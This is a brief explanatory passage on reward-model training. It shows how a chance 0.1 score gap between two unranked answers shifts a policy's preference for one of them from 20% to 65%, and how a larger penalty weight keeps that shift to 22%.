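To keep that benefit, the developer has to keep an unranked pair unranked in training. Leaving the disputed comparisons out of the data isn't enough, because the reward model will still score both answers, and a chance difference of 0.1 raised C from 20% to 65%. She would need to hold the two scores equal or use a stronger penalty. With a penalty weight of 1 instead of 0.05, the same difference would raise C to only 22%.
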